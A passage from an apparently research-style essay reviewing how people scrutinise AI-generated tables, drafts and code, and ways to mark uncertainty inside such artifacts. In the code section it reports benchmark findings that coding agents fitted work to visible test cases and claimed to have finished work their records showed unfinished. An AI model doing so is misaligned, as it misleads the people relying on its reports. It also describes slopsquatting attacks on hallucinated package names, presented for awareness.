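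Anthropic first suggests that people treat work as finished when it looks finished, which is close to the critics' view. But it also suggests that factual precision may matter less for the things people make as artifacts, such as the design of an app's screen, and that people may check artifacts where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code, testing the app or sending a draft to a colleague. Users who explain their goal and give examples at the start may also leave less context for Claude to miss.

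The comparison also doesn't separate structured output from prose. Anthropic counts documents as artifacts, so an essay or a cover letter could count as an artifact, while a table in an ordinary chat reply might not. The published figures don't report documents separately from code, charts and apps, so they are consistent with structure lowering scrutiny, but also with only essays having that effect.

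### What prompts users to check

A larger study gives some indication of how much the task matters. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) collected 489,283 exchanges from two public sets of chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify the user's next message after each answer as checking ("Are you sure?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") or accepting (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged in 28.7% of the 368,644 exchanges where they replied to a checkable claim or recommendation.

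How much people checked and challenged responses varied with the subject. Biswas and Lin identified the 10% of longer conversations with the most checking and challenging. These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. If people question writing less in any format, and many of Claude's artifacts are pieces of writing, the task could account for some of the gap Anthropic found.

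The study also provides evidence on whether hedges prompt people to check answers. If they do, removing hedges from a table should make readers less careful. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers with words of uncertainty than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. These differences are small and may have other causes, since hedges are probably more common in answers that people would doubt anyway. In technical conversations, users checked hedged answers slightly more (8%) but challenged them less (14%). Perhaps people who see a hedge ask about the answer instead of objecting to it.

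Prose can also look well supported. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address. The software that detected such appeals was right only about two thirds of the time, which lowers the first figure to roughly 21%. Reading "according to official guidance" without a link is much like reading an unsourced table cell. However, these appeals didn't seem to make users less careful, since users were somewhat more likely to check or challenge answers that contained them than other answers.

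Biswas and Lin didn't record whether an answer contained a table, code or any particular layout, so they can't say whether format changes these rates. Like Anthropic, they also couldn't see checks that users made elsewhere. A user who looked something up, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting the answer without scrutiny.

### An experiment with polished drafts

Experiments can avoid that blind spot by giving everyone the same errors to find. Atlassian, which sells software for writing and sharing documents at work, asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT support desk. The proposal contained two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by support requests. Some reviewers saw a rough draft, and others saw a version that AI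 had polished by correcting the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language.

Reviewers of the polished draft were 22% less likely to report the missing plan and 15% less likely to report the poor measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised. Atlassian gives only relative changes in detection. A 22% drop would mean 11 percentage points if half of the reviewers of the rough draft had reported the flaw, but about 2 points if a tenth had.

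Atlassian interprets polish as a signal to "drop your guard", but reviewers spent 62% longer on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly. If they had relaxed, they would probably have skimmed it. The business language may instead have made the proposal harder to follow and its flaws harder to notice. The two figures also imply that the polished draft was longer, unless reviewers spent the extra time on something other than reading, so the content probably differed slightly between versions.

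A third group saw the polished draft with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback. The share who considered it highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%, and people were as willing to criticise it as they were the rough draft. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish, but it does not report separately how many flaws this group found. The request for feedback could also have made people more willing to criticise even without the label.

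The company has an interest in this conclusion, because it lets customers keep using AI to polish documents as long as they add a label. It did publish some material unfavorable to AI polish, including its advice that an unpolished draft is faster to read and easier to respond to. Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about equally often with and without polish, while the youngest and most junior workers did much worse with it. This resembles the pattern among radiologists, although the reviewers were judging a colleague's proposal rather than advice from a machine.

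### Polish or structure?

Polish is how finished the wording and appearance are, and structure is the arrangement of content in a fixed form. They often occur together, but a plain-text table with spelling mistakes and uneven columns is structured but unpolished, and a carefully edited essay is polished but has little structure. Claude's artifacts typically have both, so Anthropic's figures can't separate their effects. Atlassian's experiment mainly changed the polish, but it also added formatting.

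The experiments that changed structure while keeping the quality of presentation roughly constant found little support for premise 4. Readers trusted fact boxes no more than well-written text, and argument maps didn't make people accept more of an AI's answers overall. Atlassian's results suggest that polish is the more likely cause of reduced criticism, but this evidence is tentative because it comes from one proposal and the company's own summary. The label added a few words without changing the existing wording or formatting. If it really restored people's willingness to criticise, they had been holding back because they believed the work was finished.

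A direct test of whether polish or structure makes readers miss flaws would need four versions of the same flawed proposal: rough prose, polished prose, a rough table and a polished table. Readers should miss more flaws in both polished versions if polish is the cause, and in both tables, including the rough one with spelling mistakes, if structure is the cause.

A chatbot's prose is already polished, since current models rarely misspell a word or leave a sentence unfinished. That polish could help explain why people question AI answers too little in general. It would explain extra trust in tables over paragraphs only if readers take neat rows and columns as a further sign that the work is finished.

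## Code, where running and testing can earn trust

A reader can check a program by running it, but has to check a table's figures against another source. According to premise 5, structured outputs gain more acceptance than their extra accuracy justifies. Code is the hardest case for that premise, because a programmer who accepts a program after a good test has good reason to trust it.

### What each check establishes

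Suppose an engineer asks a model for a Python function that fetches a customer's record from service B and retries if B doesn't reply. The engineer gives no numbers, so the model picks a timeout of 5 seconds, after which the function abandons a request, and a limit of three retries. Both values are guesses, since the model has no information about how fast B is.

| Check | What it establishes | What it could miss in this function |
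|---|---|---|
| The file parses | The text follows the rules of Python | A call to a function that doesn't exist |
| The program runs | The lines that ran didn't crash on this input | A mistake in the retry code, if B replied the first time |
| The program passes its tests | The results were right in the cases somebody wrote down | A timeout too short for the real service |
| The program does what the engineer wanted | The function works in actual use | – |

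In languages that require compiling, this step catches some errors that parsing misses, such as text where the program needs a number. It wouldn't help here, because 5 and 50 are both valid timeouts.

The engineer's tests finish quickly because they use a stand-in for service B that replies instantly. In one test, the stand-in fails twice before it replies. That rules out a limit of zero or one retry, but the function would pass with a limit of 2, 3 or 3,000. The function passes all the tests, and would do so with any reasonable timeout.

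At the end of the month, the real service B gets busy and takes 8 seconds to reply. The function gives up on each request after 5 seconds and reports a failure after four attempts, 20 seconds in all. With a timeout of 10 seconds, the user would have received the record in 8 seconds. The retries also send four requests instead of one to a service that is already busy.

How much trust a passed test earns depends on how many wrong programs the test would catch. Let $p$ be the share of programs that are right and $c$ the share of wrong programs that the tests catch. If right programs always pass, the share of passing programs that are right is

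$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-c)}$$

If 70 of 100 programs are right and the tests catch 60% of the wrong ones, the 70 right programs and 12 wrong ones pass, so 85% of passing programs are right. That is 15 points higher than the rate for untested programs, so a programmer who accepts passing programs 15 points more often than untested ones gives them no unearned authority. If the tests catch only 20% of the wrong programs, 74% of passing programs are right, and more than 10 of those 15 points are unearned. The engineer's tests could never have caught the bad timeout, so passing them was no evidence that 5 seconds was right.

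Real programs contain mistakes that a weak test would miss. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, describe a program written by CodeLlama, an older open-weight model. The program had to compare every pair of items in a list but compared only neighbouring items, so it would pass any test in which the matching items were next to each other.

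### Why configuration files are worse placed

If the engineer keeps the timeout in a YAML file, the line might read `timeout: 5`. A parser will accept it, and so will a schema that requires a positive number. But tests often use their own settings instead of the file the live system will load, so the value may not be tested until customers are using the service. If the program expects milliseconds, the file is still valid, but the timeout is a thousandth of the intended five seconds.

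Some settings matter only in rare events. If a model guesses how many days a company should keep its backups, nobody may discover that the number is too low until someone needs a backup that has already been deleted. An invented setting can also go unnoticed, because some programs ignore keys they don't recognise and use their defaults. Engineers can test a configuration file on a copy of the system first, but that won't reveal a timeout that is too short unless the copy is as busy as the real system.

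A case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how doubt about a setting can disappear once the setting is written down. The task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before any code existed, a model estimated a 45% chance of success. The biggest risk it listed was that the programmer needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, and had no reference for it. After reading the finished patch, another copy of the model estimated an 82% chance and commented that the "logic seems sound". The patch failed. The setting's name may not have been the cause, but it was no longer the main risk in the second assessment.

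### Packages that don't exist

Packages are code that people publish for others to reuse. Programmers install them by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, the installation normally fails, so the mistake looks easy to catch.

But anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under one of them, a technique called slopsquatting. The malicious package then installs without an error, so the programmer gets no warning that the model invented the name. A successful installation shows only that a package with that name exists, not that it is the one the program needs.

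The usual baseline is Spracklen and colleagues' study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (April 2026), Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers.

| Models | Invented share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2023–24 | 5.2% |
| Open-source models, 2023–24 | 21.7% |
| Five models, 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |

The improvement is mostly in open-weight models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model in the 2026 group, invented 4.8% of the packages it mentioned, about the same as the commercial models. The group's best result, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, is no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study. Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and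 found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named didn't exist. Retrieving relevant information for the models before they answered cut that to 11.5%.

Churilov's own figures show that checking names takes care. The first versions of the paper compared names with an old list of packages and reported rates of invented names about a quarter higher than the November version, which checks every name against the live registries. Some of the names they counted as invented were correct, because a package can have one name in the registry and another in code. Python programmers install PyYAML, for instance, but import it as `yaml`.

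Attackers have used few of the invented names so far. People registered 25 of 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Asking a second model to confirm a package name isn't a reliable safeguard, since all five models invented the same 104 names.

There seem to be no comparable figures for invented configuration options. Such figures would be harder to produce because each program has its own options, which may change between versions, and there is no central registry to check.

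### Finished patches and tested patches

A testable program is no more accurate than any other until someone tests it. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested whether finished patches worked. Four models each tried five times to fix 50 real bugs in well-known Python projects, and Mehta ran the projects' tests on the results.

| Share of attempts (%) | Submitted a patch | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
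| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99 | 18 |

More than half of the patches GPT-5 submitted failed to fix the bug. Trying again wouldn't have helped much. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted five patches and all five failed. Mehta argues that the model kept repeating the same misreading, and reports that the five failed patches for a bug were far more alike than patches for different bugs. That comparison is weak, because any five patches for one bug will have a lot in common. The results themselves are better evidence, since nearly every bug led to either five successes or five failures.

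GPT-5's success rate stayed at 44% when it was instructed to write a failing test before changing any code. If a model's diagnosis of a bug is wrong, its test may well contain the same error, so a patch that passes the model's own tests deserves less trust than one that passes tests written by someone else.

Mehta also gave the models bug reports for bugs that were already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, so this test is similar to the forms with fields for information nobody has. Each model edited the correct code in 60 to 90% of its attempts. Only GPT-5 often left the code alone, in 40% of its attempts.

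These models are no longer the best available, but a newer benchmark, *AgentSWE* (2026), describes similar failures. Coding agents had to build or improve other AI agents to meet a written requirement, and the researchers tested the results on cases the coding agents hadn't seen. The coding agents fitted their work to the cases they could see, delivered programs that looked complete but didn't work, and claimed to have finished work that their own records showed was unfinished. When the task was to improve an existing agent, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average.

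The best-known experiment on how programmers judge AI code, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023), tested an assistant built on an early OpenAI model. People who used it wrote less secure code than people without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Security flaws are hard to catch by testing, because a program can return the right answer in every test and still let an attacker in. The higher confidence in worse code fits premise 5. But the comparison group had no AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of code as a format from the effect of having an assistant.

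People who ask for technical help seem to question AI answers more than people who ask for writing help, judging by Biswas and Lin's chat logs, but the logs don't show whether the people asking for technical help then ran the code. To test premise 5 directly, researchers would have to give programmers the same solutions, some of them wrong, as code and as prose descriptions, and record which ones they accepted with and without being able to run the code.

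### How well doubt about code can be measured

Without tests, a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty could at least help people choose which programs to examine first. The probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens are a poor measure. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On one set of problems, CodeLlama's tokens had an average probability of 96.2% in correct programs and 95.6% in incorrect ones. They tried 17 uncertainty measures on the finished programs, and none had an AUROC above 0.70 for any model.

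On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 problems, CodeLlama's confidence was slightly higher for its wrong programs than for its right ones. Only 6.5% of its programs passed the tests. None of the tenth with the highest confidence passed, whereas a tenth chosen at random would be expected to include about seven that did.

Token probabilities reflect how expected a piece of code is, and common code can be wrong for the task. The 5-second timeout would likely get a high probability, because many published programs use round numbers like it.

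*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) does better by combining three signals that suit programs:

- The model's uncertainty about its five least certain tokens, because one wrong symbol can break a program and an average over all tokens would hide it.
- The agreement among ten plans for solving the problem, which the model writes in ordinary language.
- The share of ten tests, also written by the model, that the program passes.

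Across five models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from work on prose. To measure what each signal contributed, the researchers removed the signals one at a time for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a set of short Python problems.

| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.748 |
| Without the token signal | 0.746 |
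| Without the plans | 0.739 |
| Without the tests | 0.617 |

In this case, nearly all the useful information came from running the program. But for Qwen3-14B on a set of introductory competition problems, the token signal alone had a higher AUROC (0.813) than the tests alone (0.745). Still, some of what looks like better self-knowledge comes from ordinary testing, using tests the model wrote itself.

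A score for the whole program doesn't show where the mistake is. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, estimate the chance that each line needs editing. They collected programs that failed their tests, mostly had stronger models repair them with as few changes as possible, and labelled the changed lines as wrong. In one program by GPT-4o, only one comparison sign had to change. They trained software to predict these labels from the internal state of a small model that reads the code.

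They measure success with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting an edited line as 1 and an unedited one as 0. Always predicting the average rate gives a fairly low score without any insight, so they calculate the improvement over that:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the method}}{\text{Brier score of always predicting the average rate}}$$

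If 10% of lines need editing, predicting 10% for every line scores 0.09. The best methods reached a skill of about 0.2, which in this example would lower the score to 0.072. That improvement could help programmers decide where to look first, but it is far from reliably finding the wrong line. The labels also come from tests, so the guessed timeout, which passed its tests, would count as a line that needs no editing.

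Programmers can also ask a model how likely its code is to work. Kaddour and colleagues did this for 100 difficult tasks, with a second copy of each model reviewing the finished patch.

| | Average predicted chance of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewing models were far too confident and barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. They did slightly better when they predicted success before any patch existed, even though they had less information. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. If so, work that looks finished may mislead models, as critics worry it misleads people.

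Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs helped in some cases. One model gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but its estimate fell to 25% when the prompt asked for problems, because it found that a later step would drop the new field from the output. The patch did fail. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the request lowered confidence in good and bad patches equally, so it didn't help the model tell them apart.

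### Whether doubt helps models correct their own code

A measure of doubt might still be useful for deciding when a model should try again. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. One version discarded a program and generated another when a measure of the model's doubt was high. The other kept generating programs until one passed the tests. Both allowed at most five attempts.

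| Right programs (%) | First attempt | Retry when unsure | Retry until tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama 3.2 3B | 39 | 29 | 45 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 61 | 58 | 87 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama 3.2 3B | 27 | 24 | 37 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 30 | 26 | 37 |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 18 | 24 | 38 |

Acting on doubt lowered accuracy in five of the six cases, apparently because the software replaced good programs with worse ones. I read this more as evidence that it didn't help than as evidence that it did harm, because the HumanEval results come from only 31 problems, and two of the three drops there are a difference of one problem each.

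The gains from testing also need a caveat, because the software appears to have used the same tests to decide when to stop and to grade the result. If so, further attempts could not lower the grade. A programmer whose own tests are weaker than the final ones would gain less. Rakasi and colleagues also report one measure of doubt that correlated well with correctness (up to 0.84), but they calculated it by generating several programs and counting how many passed the tests, so it can't replace testing.

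### Comments as a place for doubt

A comment is the natural place for a hedge in code. The model could have written `timeout = 5  # guessed, check how long B takes`. The comment wouldn't affect how the program runs, and the engineer would have known what to check.

Some developers do write such notes about AI code. Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, collected 6,540 different comments from public Python and JavaScript projects that mention an AI tool. In 81 of them, the developer admitted to a shortcoming or unfinished work. One wrote, "This is totally GPT generated and I'm not sure it works". Another kept a function that Copilot suggested, with the remark "I have no clue what the regex is doing" (a regex is a compact pattern for searching text).

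| How the developer described the AI's role | Comments |
|---|---|
| Its code might be fine but needs checking | 34 |
| Its code caused a problem | 22 |
| It helped with an existing problem | 19 |
| Unclear | 6 |

The 81 comments are only about 1% of the total, but that share is a poor measure of how often developers have doubts. The researchers counted a comment only if it included a conventional tag such as "TODO" or "FIXME", so they would have missed a plain "not sure about this". Developers who have doubts may also test the code or delete it instead of writing a comment. The comments do show that some people keep AI code they don't understand and add a hedge that the model didn't supply.

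Whether models write such notes themselves is an open question. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering it, with an analysis of comments by 88 models. Among the 16 models that solved at least 80% of the problems, comments took up from 0.1% to 71.4% of the output. Most models commented in much the same way on problems they solved and problems they failed, so a long explanation above a function isn't a sign that the function works. The researchers sorted comments by whether they explained a choice or described what the code does, but they didn't count expressions of doubt.

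Indirect evidence suggests that models seldom volunteer doubt about code. Rathnasuriya and Yang told models to write a program only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to answer "I don't know", which carried no penalty. In their published example, a model asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares wrote a program that checks for a sum instead. They report that the other models behaved similarly, but don't say how often. Prompts may be part of the reason. Rakasi and colleagues told their models to return only Python code with no explanation, and a model that takes that literally may leave out comments too.

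*Code Is More Than Text* reports an AUROC of 0.375, which is worse than guessing, when the researchers measured the model's uncertainty using only the words in its comments. The paper advises programmers not to rely on a model's stated confidence, but this result doesn't test stated confidence, because the researchers measured how sure the model was of its wording, not what the comments said. A model could be completely certain of its wording while writing a comment that says it guessed.

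Asking for hedged comments probably wouldn't make the code worse. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues gave weaker models a stronger model's comment describing a correct solution, then had them write the program. This raised their success rate by 17 points on average. Rewriting the comments in a hedged style didn't reduce the benefit, but making one key step wrong removed it.

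## Ways to mark doubt inside an artifact, and whether readers use the marks

Writers can mark doubt inside an artifact in many ways, such as adding a comment that labels something as a guess. Every common format allows some kind of mark, but a mark is useful only if it survives when software processes the file and if it changes what readers do.

### Records and configuration files

The engineer who documented the company's services thought that service A probably calls service B, but had not seen the code. A JSON record can hold all of that:

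```json
{
  "caller": "A",
  "callee": "B",
  "status": "probable",
  "source": "engineer's account, code not seen",
  "function_called": null,
  "function_called_absent_reason": "not-performed"
}
```

The status and source fields preserve both qualifiers. The null is an escape value, and the last field gives the reason for it. Without that reason, a reader couldn't tell whether nobody had looked for the function's name or a program had failed to extract it.

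Hospitals exchange records with similar gaps, and FHIR, a standard for health data, has a set of codes called "data absent reason" for explaining them. A draft of the next version lists 15 codes (HL7, 2025), seven of which would suit the missing function name.

| FHIR code | Meaning in a health record | Meaning for the function that A calls |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown` | A value should exist, but the sender doesn't know it | A calls some function of B, but the engineer doesn't know which |
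| `asked-unknown` | Someone asked the source, who didn't know | The engineer asked A's team, who couldn't name it |
| `not-asked` | The workflow never led to the value | The documentation form has no question about it |
| `not-performed` | Nobody carried out the test | Nobody has read the code |
| `masked` | Security or privacy rules prevent disclosure | The engineer may not share details of the code |
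| `not-applicable` | No proper value exists | A doesn't call B |
| `error` | A system or workflow failed | The program that scans the code crashed |

The codes help a colleague decide what to do next. Someone who sees `not-performed` can read the source code, while someone who sees `asked-unknown` knows not to ask A's team again.

HL7's *FHIR Extensions Pack* (2026) defines an extension, an optional addition to a standard field, through which a sender attaches the code. In an example from HL7 Europe, a patient's record has no birth date, but a companion field called `_birthDate` contains the code `unknown`. This design fails safely because the code replaces the value, so a program that ignores the extension finds no birth date. By contrast, a program that ignored `"status": "probable"` would treat A's call to B as a fact.

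A sender can mark why a value is missing only if it knows the reason. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* tells American systems to omit an element if they have neither the value nor the reason for its absence. Receivers must then conclude only that the sender's system doesn't have the data. A model that fills in a form could invent a reason as easily as a value, for example by writing `asked-unknown` when nobody had asked.

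A reason can also reveal too much, because someone who sees `masked` in a patient's record learns that information is being withheld. In response to a change request, HL7 drafted advice to use `unknown` instead, which protects the patient but makes the record less informative.

A confidence field, such as `"confidence": 0.8`, takes only one line, but it doesn't give a colleague a way to check the claim, and a model's own scores are often a poor guide to its errors. In a source field, the model may name a file that doesn't support the claim, but a reader can open the file and check.

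Configuration files are harder to hedge because software acts on them. A program would discard the engineer's YAML comment when it loaded the file. Docker Compose ignores keys that begin with `x-`, so the engineer could instead add `x-unconfirmed: "A may not need B, code not seen"`. Other programs could still read that key, and one that draws diagrams could use it to make the arrow dashed. The key would record the doubt for readers, but Compose would still start B before A.

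### Tables

The simplest way to mark doubt about a quantity is to give a range. If the engineer thinks A sends B between 20 and 60 requests a minute, the cell can contain "20–60". The engineer also has to state what the range covers, since it might be a statistical interval, the lowest and highest values in a log, or a guess. A range can't show doubt about whether A calls B at all, so marking that doubt requires a column for the quality of the evidence.

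GRADE is a well-developed model for such a column. Medical reviewers use it to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as imprecise results or evidence from patients unlike the ones in question. They sometimes raise it, for instance when an effect is very large, and they explain their decisions in notes.

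In the table of services, a call that appears in the logs could start with a high rating, and one that an engineer recalls could start with a low rating. If the logs came from a test system, the rating would drop a level, because A might behave differently in live use. The column takes little space, but somebody has to assess the evidence for every row. If a model fills it in without assessing the evidence, the ratings are unsupported claims too, and they make the rest of the table look checked.

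The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the probability of a result separately from its confidence in that judgment. Its likelihood terms have fixed ranges, so "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence. In that style, the engineer might write "A calls B: likely, low confidence", because one person's recollection is weak evidence.

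Terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely" fail when readers don't share the writer's scale. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported that people in many countries interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the percentages next to the words reduced the problem.

NUSAP, which Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1990, gives the most detail about a single number. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Assessment is a judgment of how reliable the figure is, and pedigree is a score for how somebody produced it. The engineer's estimate might look like this:

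| Numeral | Unit | Spread | Assessment | Pedigree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | requests per minute | ±20 | Rough, probably too low | 1 out of 4: one person's recollection |

A reader can see at once that 40 isn't a measurement. But a table with ten such figures would need 50 cells, so NUSAP suits a few important numbers better than a whole spreadsheet.

### Diagrams

The engineer could draw a dashed arrow from A to B and add a legend. Solid arrows would mark calls seen in the code or the logs, and dashed arrows would mark inferred calls. In Mermaid, a language for writing diagrams as text, the dashed arrow is written `A -.-> B` instead of `A --> B`.

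A colleague who pastes half of the diagram into a presentation may leave out the legend, and anyone who knows UML may then take a dashed arrow for a reply or a dependency. A label on the arrow, such as "reported, code not seen", is harder to lose and gives the basis for the claim, but 40 such labels would make the diagram hard to read.

Missing arrows need a mark too, because a service with no outgoing arrows may make no calls, or nobody may have checked. The engineer could shade every service whose code nobody has examined. Readers would then know that if an unshaded service has no outgoing arrows, somebody looked and found no calls.

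A designer can also make the drawing itself look provisional, with wobbly lines or vague edges. For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019), Jessica Hullman interviewed 13 influential chart designers, four of whom associated uncertainty with deliberately inexact forms. In a 2012 experiment by Boukhelifa and colleagues, people found sketchy lines as intuitive a sign of uncertainty as blurred ones, though they preferred dashes.

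A sketchy line can mark a claim as doubtful without a number, so it can't imply a precise degree of doubt that nobody has measured. But it doesn't show why the claim is doubtful, and readers may take it for decoration. The drawing program Excalidraw makes every line look hand-drawn by default, so a wobbly arrow there doesn't signal doubt.

### Code

A comment such as `# A probably calls B, code not seen` preserves the engineer's whole claim but has no effect when the program runs. An assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false, can test the claim. If the engineer has a function that lists the services A has contacted, the program could include:

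```python
assert "service-b" in services_contacted_by("service-a")
```

If the list doesn't include B, the assertion stops the program instead of letting it continue on an assumption that may be false. This works only if someone can state the doubt as a condition and has the data to test it. Python also skips assertions in optimised mode.

The assertion itself may be wrong, and programmers are poor at noticing. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions that OpenAI models had written. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

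In the paper's opening example, an assertion tests a program that looks in a list for two numbers that are close in value. The assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject a correct program when the only close pair was 3 and 3. Someone reading the line quickly could easily miss this.

Comments that explained the assertions didn't improve the programmers' judgment overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgments than accurate ones, yet programmers were more confident with them (4.25) than with no comment (3.99). All the comments described what an assertion did, and none was marked as a guess, so the experiment doesn't show how programmers would respond to a hedge.

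A model can also leave a deliberate gap. If it has to reconstruct service A from the engineer's notes, it doesn't know which function of B to call. Instead of inventing `get_customer`, it could write:

```python
raise NotImplementedError("Which function of B does A call? Code not seen")
```

The program stops with this message when it reaches the line, so the gap is the closest thing code has to an escape value. It is much harder to overlook than a comment. But the program won't work until someone fills the gap, so users who want running code will favour a model that guesses, and benchmarks that count passed tests will score that model higher.

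The most ambitious way to mark doubt in code is to have a variable hold a probability distribution instead of a single value. Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley proposed a type for this in 2014, `Uncertain<T>`, where `T` is the kind of data, such as a number or a yes/no value. One of their main examples was GPS, because programs often treat its approximate positions as exact.

Suppose B's reply time follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 (invented figures). An ordinary program might store only the 4, and the test `reply_time < 5` would be true. With `Uncertain<T>`, the test has a 69% chance of being true. An `if` statement passes by default when that chance is above 50%, but the programmer can require 95%, in which case the condition fails. Calculations also produce distributions, so the total time for two independent calls in a row has a mean of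 8 seconds and a standard deviation of about 2.8.

The claim that A calls B would be a yes/no value with, for example, an 80% chance of being true. A program that draws diagrams could use that value, while one that shuts down B could do so only if the chance that A calls it was below 1%. This is the only method here that makes software act differently depending on the degree of doubt.

The weakness of `Uncertain<T>` is that somebody has to supply the distribution. A GPS receiver estimates its own error, but nobody has measured the 80%. `Uncertain<T>` would carry that invented figure through every later calculation, and the results would look more rigorous than the guess they were based on.

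### Highlighting doubtful code

An editor could highlight doubtful code as a word processor underlines spelling mistakes. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers each tried to correct three faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

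| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit. Programmers kept 74% of these tokens when they were highlighted and 77% when they weren't. Many of the tokens were in places where several choices would have worked, such as the name of a new variable, and one participant dismissed the highlights as noise.

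The edit highlights did better, but the evidence is weaker than it may look in the table. Programmers were clearly faster with them than with the highlights on improbable tokens, but the evidence that they were faster than with no highlights is marginal (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit highlights directed attention, since programmers kept only 35% of the highlighted tokens, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting.

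These highlights also relied on information that no product would have about new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues had six other programmers correct each program first, then highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed, so the highlights came close to marking the actual errors. The experiment therefore shows that well-placed marks can help, but not that software can place them well. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes finding the faulty lines as substantially harder than judging whether a whole answer is right.

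Even a nearly ideal mark may make the unmarked code look safe. In one program, the only highlight was on a "0" that didn't belong there. Deleting it was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with the edit highlights made this incomplete repair, about the same share as in the other groups. But they submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with the other kind of highlight. With so few people, this is only a hint of over-reliance.

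Several participants complained that a highlight didn't show them what to do. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant designed to solve this problem. When a programmer selects a highlighted token, the assistant lists the model's alternatives and explains how each would change the program. In early tests, too many highlights overwhelmed people, so a second model picks out the choices that matter, usually only a handful.

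Eighteen programmers used HiLDe for some security-related tasks and an ordinary assistant for others. Their code had 31% fewer security flaws with HiLDe (2.67 on average, against 3.89), and they took 76 seconds to accept a suggestion instead of 36. With the ordinary assistant, every solution to a task involving passwords stored them insecurely. Testing did not alert participants to the flaws, since 70 of the 72 solutions passed the basic tests.

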